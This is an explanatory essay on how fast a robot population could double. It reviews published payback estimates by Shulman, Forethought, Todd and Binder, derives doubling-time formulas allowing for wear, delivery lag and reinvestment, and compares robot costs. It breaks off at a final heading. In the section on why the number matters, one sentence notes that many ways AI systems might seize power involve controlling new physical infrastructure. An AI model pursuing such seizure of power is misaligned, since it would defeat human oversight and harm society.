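# How fast a robot population could double, estimated from robot prices and output

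## What the estimate is and what it assumes

Researchers who write about the economics of advanced AI have estimated how quickly robots could double in number if they could do all the work of building more robots. As a first guess, they divide what a robot costs to make by the value of the work it does in a year. The result is the robot's payback time, which is how long it needs to earn enough to pay for a second robot. This calculation alone gives between six weeks and five months. Counting the new factories that a growing fleet would need can lengthen the estimate to a year or two, but researchers who also expect robots to become cheaper to make bring it back to about a year or less.

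Suppose, as a made-up example, that a robot costs $60,000 to make. In a year it does work that an employer would otherwise pay people $90,000 to do (its annual output value), and its electricity, repairs and computing cost $10,000. The net value of its work is then $80,000 a year. Dividing $60,000 by $80,000 gives 0.75 years, or nine months. If the owner spends all the net earnings on more robots, each robot has funded another after nine months, and the number of robots has roughly doubled.

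### The machines, the fleet and the doubling

The robot fleet is all working robots, whatever their form. The fleet doubling time is how long the fleet takes to double in number. Robots that replace worn-out ones don't add to that number.

The typical factory robot today is a jointed arm, fixed in place and usually programmed for one task. Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most new ones move things or feed other machines, and about one in six welds or solders, as Yeni Şafak reports in *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

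A humanoid is a general-purpose robot with arms, hands and usually legs, built to work where people work. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes one in Brooklyn that is two metres tall, with pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Most of the estimates use the humanoid as their unit because the value of its work is easy to estimate. A robot that can take over a person's job does work worth roughly that person's wage. A count of all robots is harder to convert into a value, because a welding arm and a humanoid each count as one robot however much work they do.

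If robots build the robots, growth compounds, because a fleet twice as large can build twice as many and each doubling takes as long as the one before. By contrast, a factory with a fixed human workforce makes about the same number of robots every year. A fleet of five million robots would reach 55 million after ten years if it grew by five million a year, and about five billion if it doubled every year.

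### Who has made the estimate

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the first of the published estimates. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he estimated how soon a robot could earn back its price and what new factories would add to that. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he also applied this reasoning to computer chips and solar panels. Benjamin Todd's notes, *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), cover what robots cost, how many the world might want and how far car factories could switch to making them. *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published in May 2025, gives both the payback calculation and a second one based on the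 output of whole factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI in April 2026, studies factory building and the supply of parts, and mostly leaves aside robots that build robots. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) summarises for general readers a series he began earlier that year with *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which uses US industry accounts to work out how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

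These people read and advise one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be. When Todd reposted his notes as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he told readers that long-time followers of Shulman would find little new in them. Shulman told Patel that an earlier report by Davidson on AI progress had developed from Shulman's own work. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the factory calculation, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

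Using a different approach, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, to the point where machines can replicate themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not bring it about without automated production. Their finding supports the claim that copying matters, but doesn't establish whether a copy takes two months or five years.

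### What "robots building robots" means

Assembling a robot is the last step in a long chain of production. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot could be assembling others of its kind in less than two years, but the parts would still have to be made. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, according to Denain and Rivière. These come from specialised suppliers, who need machine tools. The tools are made from steel and electronics, and making steel takes ore, coal and electricity.

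Davidson and Hadshar, at Forethought, use "self-replication" to describe a large set of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for one another and can together reproduce everything in the set. No single robot in their account can copy itself. They expect many of the early machines to be humanoids, since most equipment has been laid out for human hands, and they expect later designs to drop that constraint. Shulman asked Patel much the same question, which was how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another set like it.

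Dividing a robot's cost by the value of its yearly work only partly answers how fast a robot population could double. The calculation compares one machine with one wage, and it counts the factories that build robots only to the extent that the robot's price already includes their cost.

The full set matters because human labour currently limits industry, and workers can't be manufactured. As Shulman explained in the 80,000 Hours interview, if a country builds more factories without more people to staff them, each extra machine is worth less. That limit disappears once machines can do every job in the chain, including making more machines. Economists call this condition full automation, and every calculation of a fleet doubling time depends on it or on something close to it.

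### What the authors assume

The estimates assume that AI can control robot bodies as well as people control their own, that this control is cheap, and that physical technology stays roughly as it is today.

**Control as good as a person's.** Today's robots do not meet this condition. Todd wrote at the start of 2025 that they barely had the dexterity of a toddler. They have improved a good deal since, but Denain and Rivière judged in April 2026 that most humanoids could do little useful work. More than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Hindustan Times. Some humanoids do work in factories. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, they load parts successfully more than 98% of the time, but each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled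 worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*.

Binder argues that the gap will close because the machinery has long been good enough and only control is missing. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines could do skilled work when a human operated them remotely. They have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have since built structures under the sea and performed surgery. Binder reasons that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to run such machines. Some early evidence supports him. OpenAI did not design its Astra model for the physical world, but Hindustan Times reports that the model can teach itself to paint a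 picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera.

Hands are the weak point in this argument. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, told the same paper that robotic hands can be extremely dexterous but cannot match the sensitivity of human hands; a person can find a single grain of sand by touch. Binder answers that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no feeling. That seems right, but it shows only that the work is possible, not that it can be done at the ordinary pace. The estimate depends on pace, because a robot that takes twice as long over every task does half the work in a year and takes at least twice as long to pay for itself.

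The estimate assumes that the AI controlling the robots is cheap to run. If the AI cost as much as the wages it replaced, a robot would never pay for itself. Todd allows that the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, or almost $88,000 a year for a robot working around the clock, but he expects the cost to become negligible within about six years as algorithms get more efficient. Davidson and Hadshar assume abundant AI labour from the start, and they assume it also does the planning, design and supervision that robot makers now pay people for.

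The estimate assumes that technology stays as it is, though some sources keep to this more closely than others. Forethought and Binder hold physical technology fixed to find out how far copying alone would go without inventions. Shulman keeps to robots "as we understand" them but lets ordinary improvements and mass production lower their cost. Todd's notes depend on better hardware and much lower costs. Binder later relaxes the assumption in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, where he lets producers switch to other existing methods that suit cheap machine labour.

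Binder describes his fixed-technology result as a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to speed up invention. That holds only if full automation arrives. The first and third assumptions conflict if matching a human worker takes better robot hands than anyone makes today, because today's technology then couldn't produce the robot the calculation assumes.

The estimates also mostly leave out politics. Forethought notes that people may choose not to automate all physical labour, and Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but doubts that it could stop it everywhere. Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum reasonably commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

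### Why people want the number

The fleet doubling time helps in judging how soon advanced AI would change physical industry. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can copy the software almost instantly and run millions of copies in parallel, but each robot has to be built in a factory. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect what they call an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, to start later and run more slowly than the matching feedback loop in AI research. The doubling time helps show how much more slowly it would run. If it is a few months, very capable AI would remake mining, construction and manufacturing within a few years of gaining control of good robots, whereas if it is ten years, governments and workers would have decades to adjust. Forethought points out that the doubling time also matters for AI itself, because a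 larger industrial base means more electricity and chips, and because many of the ways AI systems might seize power involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

The other use of the estimate is to work out how much of an advantage a head start gives. In Binder's simplest case, the economy doubles every year, so a country two years ahead of its rival produces four times as much. If the economy doubled every six months, the same lead would give it sixteen times the output, and if it doubled every four years, only about 1.4 times. Shulman concludes in the 80,000 Hours interview that countries which hold back risk falling hopelessly behind those which do not. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country with a fifth of the world's industry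 would match all the others combined after two doublings, provided that the others did not grow.

Other countries could avoid most of the gap by buying the leader's robots or building their own early on. How long they have to react depends on the doubling time.

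## From payback time to doubling time

A robot fleet's doubling time can be shorter or longer than the payback time of a single robot, depending on how soon the owner spends the earnings on new robots, what share of the earnings goes to other things, how long robots last, and how long a new robot takes to start work.

Suppose a hypothetical robot costs $60,000 to make and nets $120,000 a year after running costs. Todd estimates that maintenance costs a third of a robot's cost each year and electricity about three cents an hour. For this robot, that is $20,000 a year for maintenance and, if it works around the clock, about $260 for electricity. If the AI that controls it costs almost nothing, the robot must do about $140,000 of work a year to net $120,000.

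With C for the cost of a robot and V for the net value of its yearly work, the payback time is

P = C/V = 60,000/120,000 = 0.5 years, or six months.

### Reinvesting at once

If someone with 100 of these robots saves the earnings until they cover 100 more, the fleet doubles in one payback time. It doubles sooner if the owner buys robots every month. In the first month the fleet nets $1 million, which buys about 17 robots. Those start earning too, so the second month's earnings buy about 19, and the fleet passes 200 during the fifth month.

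The limiting case is continuous reinvestment, where every dollar goes into new robots as soon as it comes in. Each robot then adds V/C robots a year, so the fleet's growth rate is

g = V/C = 2 per year.

A fleet growing continuously at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years, where e is about 2.718. It doubles when e^(gt) equals 2, after 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Since g is 1/P, the doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, or 4.2 months for the invented robot.

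Forethought skips this conversion and treats a five-month payback time as a five-month doubling time. (Its summary table inverts the ratio, giving wage over cost, but its worked figures correctly use cost over wage.) This makes its estimate somewhat too long, because with continuous reinvestment a five-month payback gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. The other corrections mostly lengthen the estimate.

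### Wear

If robots last T years on average, the fleet loses about 1/T of its members each year, and some of the new robots only replace them:

g = V/C − 1/T.

With a three-year life, the invented fleet grows at 2 − 0.33 = 1.67 per year and doubles in 5.0 months.

Todd assumes that a robot working day and night lasts three years. Factory arms seem to last much longer. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) assumes 12 years when it estimates how many are in use, and Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, cites a pilot study from 2000 that suggested the true figure might be nearer 15. German and American tax schedules use five or six years. Müller thinks this is too short, though he expects recent low-cost robots to last less than five.

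The assumed lifetime makes little difference for the invented robot, since a twelve-year life would give a doubling time of 4.3 months instead of 5.0. It matters much more when payback is slow. A fleet with a two-year payback would double in about 20 months if the robots lasted twelve years, but would take more than four years if they lasted only three years.

Subtracting 1/T assumes that the same fraction of robots fails every year, whatever their age. The IFR instead counts every robot as retired after exactly 12 years. In a fast-growing fleet, nearly all the robots are young, so very few reach a fixed retirement age. If every invented robot worked for exactly three years, the fleet would double in 4.2 months, almost as fast as if robots never wore out. Real machines presumably fall between these two assumptions, so the simple subtraction is the more pessimistic choice.

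### Waiting for new robots

Money spent today buys a robot that starts work only after a lag of L years. The fleet that paid for today's new arrivals is therefore the fleet of L years ago, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate becomes

g = (V/C)e^(−gL) − 1/T.

Because g now appears on both sides, the usual method is to guess a value, compute the right-hand side, and adjust the guess until the two sides agree. For a six-month lag and a three-year life, g is 0.926. As a check, e^(−0.463) is 0.629, twice that is 1.259, and subtracting 0.333 gives 0.926 again. The doubling time is 0.69/0.926 years, or 9.0 months.

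Binder treats delays the same way in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, with one lag for buildings and another for everything else. He notes that the effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually until the end. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to about a year between the first spending and a working robot. That delay is plausible for a fleet that has outgrown the existing factories, since Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

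The lag makes payback time a poor stand-in for doubling time. If robots last three years and pay for themselves in six months, the hypothetical fleet doubles in six months only if the lag is about 40 days. With a longer lag, doubling takes longer than payback.

The doubling time can still be shorter than the lag. If new robots took three years to arrive, the hypothetical fleet would double about every 23 months, because the owner would keep placing larger orders before the earlier ones arrived.

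These figures describe a fleet that is already growing steadily, with enough robots on order to sustain that growth. A fleet that starts with none on order receives no new robots for the first six months, while some of its existing ones wear out. Its first doubling takes about 15 months and its second about nine.

The lag also weakens the effect of cheaper robots. Forethought reckons that the growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make, but this is exactly true only in the simplest version of the model, which has no wear or lag. If the hypothetical robot cost $30,000 instead of $60,000, with the same lag and lifetime, the growth rate would rise from 0.93 to 1.53 a year and the doubling time would fall from 9.0 months to 5.4.

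### Reinvesting only part of the earnings

Owners may not want to put everything back into robots. Let s be the share of net earnings that they spend on robots, including replacements for worn-out ones:

g = s(V/C)e^(−gL) − 1/T.

If the owner of the invented fleet reinvests half, s(V/C) falls from 2 to 1 and the growth rate is 0.461 (e^(−0.2305) − 0.333 = 0.794 − 0.333 = 0.461). The doubling time is about 18 months, three times the payback time.

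| Assumptions for the $60,000 robot | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | 1,000 robots become, after a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All earnings reinvested at once, no wear | 2.00 | 4.2 months | 7,390 |
| With a three-year life | 1.67 | 5.0 months | 5,290 |
| With a six-month lag as well | 0.93 | 9.0 months | 2,520 |
| With only half the earnings reinvested | 0.46 | 18 months | 1,590 |

In this example, halving the reinvested share almost exactly halves the growth rate, but this does not hold in general. Wear makes the drop larger, because replacements take up a larger part of a smaller budget. The lag makes it smaller, because a delay reduces growth less when the fleet is growing slowly.

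It is unclear how much people would reinvest. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and the estimates he cites imply reinvesting between half of output and nearly all of it. He doubts that a single planner is the right picture, because firms and countries compete. In his example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. That seems a good reason to expect high reinvestment wherever rivals are watching each other, though it depends on voters and shareholders accepting delayed consumption.

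In physical terms, the share reinvested is roughly the part of the fleet's work that goes into making more robots. Forethought suggests that early autonomous robots may specialise in this work because it would be so valuable.

### When a fleet shrinks

The same formula gives the point at which a fleet stops growing. The size of the fleet is constant when the new robots it pays for each year just match the ones it loses, so that s(V/C) = 1/T. Rearranged, the fleet grows only if

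P < sT.

For the fleet to grow, the payback time has to be shorter than the robot's life multiplied by the share of earnings reinvested. If the owner reinvests everything, each robot only has to earn the price of its replacement before it wears out. The invented robot easily meets this condition. It lasts three years, so its owner has to spend only $20,000 a year per robot, a sixth of the net earnings, to keep the fleet at its present size.

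The lag can make growth very slow, but it doesn't change this threshold, so it can't turn growth into decline. In a fleet of constant size, there were as many robots six months ago as there are today, so their output could pay for just as many new ones.

A low price doesn't guarantee growth either. Suppose a robot costs $5,000, nets $4,000 a year and lasts one year. It earns less over its life than the price of a replacement, so the fleet shrinks by about 18% a year even if the owner reinvests every dollar. A fleet of $200,000 robots that each net $100,000 a year and last ten years doubles in about 21 months if new robots arrive without delay. If Müller is right that low-cost robots wear out much sooner than traditional arms, the amount each robot earns over its life could be falling along with its price.

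Whether longer hours would let the $5,000 robot earn back its price depends on whether it wears out with age or with use. Binder distinguishes structures, which mostly weather with age, from equipment with moving parts, which wears roughly in proportion to use. A robot is nearly all moving parts. If doubling its hours doubled its yearly earnings but halved its life, it would still earn $4,000 in total, and the fleet would shrink faster.

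### The fleet, yearly production and the economy

All the doubling times so far are for the fleet. In the steady growth that the formula describes, the number of new robots made each year doubles in the same time. But the fleet and yearly production can change at very different rates when production has recently sped up or slowed down.

Suppose the world has a million robots and a tenth of them wear out each year. Factories make 10,000 in the first year, and production doubles every six months, so each year's total is four times the previous year's.

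| Year | Robots made | Robots worn out | Fleet at end of year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 910,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 91,000 | 859,000 |
| 3 | 160,000 | 85,900 | 933,100 |
| 4 | 640,000 | 93,310 | 1,479,790 |
| 5 | 2,560,000 | 147,979 | 3,891,811 |

In the third year, factories make 16 times as many robots as in the first, yet the fleet is still smaller than it was at the start. It doesn't reach two million until the fifth year. After that, new robots greatly outnumber old ones, and the fleet grows nearly as fast as production.

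Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. The number of humanoids is probably growing at a similar pace, since most of them are new. But factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, which barely increases a worldwide robot population that includes five million industrial robots.

Industrial robots show the opposite pattern, with the fleet growing faster than production. Factories installed 422,271 robots in 2018 and had 2.44 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). By 2025 the number in use had doubled to five million, but yearly installations had risen only about 1.4 times, to just over 600,000, according to the IFR's latest figures. A fleet can grow for years while production stays flat, as long as factories make more robots than wear out.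 If installations stayed at 600,000 a year and each robot lasted twelve years, the number in use would rise to 7.2 million and then level off. The recent doubling therefore doesn't show that robots are multiplying in the way the payback calculation assumes.

Robot makers' revenue is also an unreliable guide to the size of the fleet, because it depends on prices as well as the number of robots sold. If production doubled every six months and the price fell by a fifth each time, revenue would take about nine months to double. If the price halved each time, revenue wouldn't grow at all.

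The whole economy usually takes longer to double than a calculation for one robot suggests, because it has to reproduce much more than robots. In Binder's scenario, a $30,000 robot that does $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks, but the fully automated economy around it takes about a year to double. Making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery together account for more than a third.

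The price of robots therefore has a limited effect on how fast that economy grows. With factories running at today's hours, Binder calculates that the economy would double in 1.1 years if labour were free, and in 1.2 years if it had to make the robots and computers that replace workers. If robots cost ten times as much, and replacing workers also took ten times as much computing, the payback time of a single robot would rise from six weeks to about 14 months, but the economy's doubling time would rise only from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

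## The published payback calculations

Binder's six weeks is the shortest published payback time for a robot. Shulman gave two estimates, in interviews in 2023 and 2024. Davidson and Hadshar published theirs in 2025, and Binder published his in 2026. All of them value a robot's work at the wages of the people it would replace. None subtracts the costs of electricity, repairs or computing, so their payback times are somewhat shorter than they would be if calculated from net earnings.

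### Shulman's two estimates

Shulman began with computer chips. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2023. He told Patel that if a GPU could do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in a few weeks.

Shulman then turned to robots. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. The best workers earn more, and a robot as good as they are could also work all the time, so he put its output at a few hundred thousand dollars a year. He concluded that the payback time for a $50,000 robot is "some months".

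He didn't spell out the multiplication, but it is easy to reconstruct from his remark earlier in the interview that an AI can work a 168-hour week, about four times as long as a person. Four times $50,000 is $200,000 a year, which gives a payback time of three months. If the robot also did twice as much each hour as an ordinary worker, it would produce $400,000 a year and pay for itself in six and a half weeks.

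This calculation combines the price of one kind of robot with the output of a rather different kind. Shulman had said that some of the nicer industrial robots cost about $50,000. Most industrial robots are fixed arms, but the calculation assumes the output of a person who can walk around a factory and use two hands. He told Patel that hands are among the more expensive parts of a robot, partly because manufacturers make so few of them. He also expected the robots to cost more than $50,000 by default in a rapid build-out, and counted on mass production, better designs and AI labour to bring the cost back down.

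Patel objected that all this concerned the financial return. Shulman agreed that the physical return would be different and said he was using the financial one as a starting point. After allowing for new factories and cheaper production, he estimated that the robot population would at first double in less than a year, and later in months.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman used a wider price range, $50,000 to $100,000, and said that an industrial robot with good enough control software could replace several factory workers. He gave no wage this time. If "several" means three to five workers who each earn $50,000 a year, the robot does $150,000 to $250,000 of work a year and pays for itself in about two and a half to eight months. A robot that ran every hour of the year would cover the shifts of more than four full-time workers, so "several" may reflect only its longer hours.

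His 2024 answer was a payback time "well under a year", but he was no longer assuming today's technology. He assumed vastly improved robots, better management, and the technical progress he would expect if the industry grew by several orders of magnitude. His answer is therefore a forecast about a later generation of robots and doesn't independently confirm the first one.

### Davidson and Hadshar's five months

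Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots appear tomorrow that can do every physical task as well as a person. The robots cost what humanoids cost today, and an unlimited supply of AI systems directs them. The robots then make more robots without human help.

Manual workers in the United States earn about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because the robots work day and night, and by two because they are more productive than the average worker:

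$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

Humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 each to produce, according to the same note, and the calculation uses $100,000. Dividing $100,000 by $240,000 a year gives 0.42 years, or five months.

The factor of three for working hours is fairly cautious. It corresponds to three eight-hour shifts, but people also take weekends and holidays off. If a full-time worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, three workers put in 6,000, which leaves the robot idle for nearly a third of the year's 8,760 hours. The factor of two for productivity is more generous, because it is the top of Davidson and Hadshar's own range. Elsewhere in the note, they estimate that the best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average. At 1.5, the payback time would be nearly seven months.

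The price makes a bigger difference to the payback time. At $30,000, the bottom of Forethought's price range, the robot would pay for itself in six and a half weeks, and at $150,000 it would take seven and a half months.

Davidson and Hadshar call the five-month figure too simple. They lengthen it to one to two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it to about a year or less because cheap AI labour would lower the cost of making robots. They trust this method less than their other one, which compares factories' yearly output with the value of the factories and their equipment.

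Besides inverting the ratio in its summary table, the note gives the yearly output of US manufacturing as $2.6bn and its physical capital as $5.4bn. Both figures should be in trillions, but the error cancels out when one is divided by the other.

The wording of the note's conclusion is more confusing. In the main text, Forethought puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". The appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades", although the paragraphs just before it give reasons to expect a time near the short end of the range. "About a year" is the better reading because both methods give that result. The nearest thing to support for "a few years" is a remark that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years.

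### Binder's six weeks

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder prices the robot's work by the hour:

$30 × 8,760 hours = $262,800 a year.

He rounds this to $260,000. A robot that costs $30,000 to make would pay for itself in 0.11 years, or about six weeks. He repeats the calculation in his August 2026 essay, where the robot replaces "a single human worker". He means one worker at a time, since covering all those hours would take more than four people.

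Binder doesn't assume the robot is better than an ordinary worker. He considers $30 an hour conservative because employers also pay for benefits, breaks, management and safety. But he leaves no time for repairs or charging. A robot that worked two-thirds of the time would take nine weeks to pay for itself.

Binder thinks a robot might cost $30,000 in mass production. He wrote in Part 1 that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. He thought a cost below $100,000 was plausible at scale, since a humanoid needs much the same parts and materials as a car. He also cited Tesla's hope of eventually selling its Optimus humanoid for less than $20,000, though he was unsure whether this was realistic in the near term. His robot would pay for itself in four and a half months if it cost $100,000, and in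 nine months if it cost $200,000.

By August, Binder was more confident. He wrote that a humanoid should cost tens of thousands of dollars if produced in the same volumes as cars, and noted that the Chinese company Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. In May he had revised his robot and computing figures to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered his growth rates. The essay still uses a robot price of $30,000 and a payback time of six weeks.

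The six-week payback time covers only the robot's body. To add the computers that control it, Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a million billion calculations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight GPUs can do about 30 times as many and costs around $425,000, including its share of the data centre. A robot working around the clock would need about $14,000 of computing hardware. With that included, the $30,000 robot costs about $44,000 and takes two months to pay for itself.

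Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing figure spans a factor of 10,000, so the computers could cost next to nothing or far more than the robot. Binder expects AI designed for a particular task to need less computing than brain-based estimates. He estimates in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that robots and computers together could replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's present wage.

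### The same calculation for computers and solar panels

Computers pay for themselves faster than robots in these calculations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considered a $30,000 chip that does $100 of work an hour. It would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous use. He added that the price included an enormous markup because so many companies wanted AI chips, so the chip would earn back its manufacturing cost even sooner.

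Binder estimates in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that one server could replace over a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week. This seems to assume well-paid workers. His figures imply about 130 full-time workers per server, and at the $30 an hour he uses for robots, a $425,000 server would take nearly three weeks to pay for itself. Payback in a week would require wages of about $85 an hour, which is closer to the pay of Shulman's professionals.

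Even three weeks is only half of Binder's payback time for a robot. If these figures are roughly right, an AI company could buy more computers with the earnings from its existing ones sooner than a robot owner could do the same with robots.

Shulman also applied the reasoning to solar panels, but measured their payback in energy instead of money. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Shulman put this at under a year for the leading types of cell, and at about two-thirds of a year for cells that take little energy to make and are used in very sunny places. Even two-thirds of a year is longer than Forethought's five months for a robot, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because an energy payback leaves out labour and every other cost.

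### Later figures

The authors have continued to discuss the subject in 2026, but they emphasise figures for larger systems than a single robot. In its summary of the July podcast with Binder, Forethought repeats his figure of a yearly doubling for the whole economy and adds that it holds even under heavy regulation.

In January, Davidson and MacAskill discussed what Forethought's list of topics calls "the case for weekly doubling times". In Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 note, doubling times of days or weeks come from biology rather than from a payback calculation. They observe that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and treat this as a guide to how fast machines might eventually copy themselves with far better technology. Their five-month figure is for robots at today's prices. Binder's robot takes about as long to pay for itself as a rat population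 takes to double, but this is a coincidence.

A reader who commented on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* described a related calculation for a machine shop that makes all its own equipment. With human staff, the shop could double its capital in about a year. The reader cut this to about five weeks by running the shop around the clock, using shorter-lived equipment and, above all, making everything five times smaller. The reader argued that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as they shrink.

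The products would also be five times smaller in each dimension, and so weigh 125 times less. The reader suggested letting the tiny machines multiply first and then using them to build full-sized ones. This might work for some equipment, but the reader noted that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way. The estimate depends on designing a new kind of miniature industry, so it gives little support to a six-week payback on a full-sized humanoid.

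### The calculations side by side

The table shows the four robot calculations in the same units. For Shulman's first estimate, "a few hundred thousand" dollars is taken to mean $200,000 to $400,000. For his second, the assumption is that a robot replaces three to five workers paid $50,000 each. The last column gives the doubling time each author arrives at after considering more than a single robot.

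| Calculation | Robot price | Value of a year's work | Payback time | Doubling time after adjustments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Shulman to Patel, 2023 | $50,000 | $200,000–400,000 | 1.5–3 months | Under a year, then months |
| Shulman to 80,000 Hours, 2024 | $50,000–100,000 | $150,000–250,000 | 2.4–8 months | Well under a year |
| Forethought, 2025 | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | About a year |
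| Binder, 2026 | $30,000 | $262,800 | 1.4 months | About a year, for the whole economy |

Forethought's payback time is about five months, roughly 3.7 times as long as Binder's six weeks. Nearly all of the difference comes from the price of the robot, which is $100,000 in Forethought's calculation, 3.3 times Binder's $30,000. The value of the yearly work differs by only about 10%. With a $100,000 robot, Binder's payback time would be four and a half months.

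The two output figures agree partly by luck. Forethought's robot works about 6,000 hours a year and does $40 of work an hour, twice its figure for the ordinary wage. Binder's works all 8,760 hours at an ordinary wage of $30. If Binder also doubled the robot's hourly output, his payback time would fall to three weeks. If Forethought left out the doubling, its payback time would rise to ten months. Combining the same assumptions differently can therefore give payback times from three weeks to ten months, a much wider range than the published answers cover.

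Each calculation also starts with pay in a rich country, but Shulman mentioned to Patel that the average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year. A robot that replaced workers earning a fifth as much would take five times as long to earn back its price.

Running costs widen the gap between the estimates. If maintenance cost a third of the robot's price each year, as Todd assumes, and the AI cost $10 per hour of work, which he allows for at first, Binder's payback time would rise from six weeks to a little over nine, and Forethought's from five months to about eight. Forethought's rises more because its $100,000 robot costs more to maintain and the owner has to pay for the AI over a longer period. If the AI cost almost nothing, maintenance alone would add less than a month to Forethought's figure and less than two days to Binder's.

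The two prices best suit different stages of growth. Forethought's $100,000 is an estimated cost for humanoids made in small numbers, so it suits the first robots that can do the work. Binder's $30,000 assumes production on the scale of the car industry, which made over 60 million vehicles a year when Shulman spoke to Patel. If the price does fall to $30,000, the payback time would start closer to five months and fall toward six weeks as production grew.

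## What a robot costs

The payback calculation uses a single figure for the cost of a robot, but the selling price can be much higher than the production cost. In 2025 Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 166,400 yuan, or about $24,500 at mid-2026 exchange rates. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports a 63% gross margin on them. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the product, so each robot cost about $9,000 to make. A payback time based on the selling price would be 2.7 times as long as one based on the production cost.

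### Which cost to use

A list price is what a maker advertises, often for the most basic version. The average selling price is revenue divided by the number of robots sold, so it reflects discounts and optional extras. The bill of materials covers only the parts, and the production cost adds assembly, testing and running the factory. The installed cost is what a customer has spent by the time the robot starts work, including tooling, safety equipment, programming and setup.

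A doubling estimate should use the robot's production cost, plus the cost of any equipment it needs before it can work. The selling price also includes the maker's profit, which doesn't use up steel, motors or machine time. If the fleet's owners also own the factory, they keep that profit and can spend it on more robots. The selling price is the right figure only for a company that has to buy its robots from someone else. The bill of materials is too low because it leaves out assembly, and robots that assemble other robots could be doing other work.

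Prices can also fall without robots becoming much easier to make. Unitree's average price fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. Its average production cost fell by only 15%, from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 by the third quarter of 2025, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). The drop in production cost may partly reflect a shift to smaller robots. Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, after launching its full-size H1, and released the smaller G1 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*.

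### Humanoids on sale in 2026

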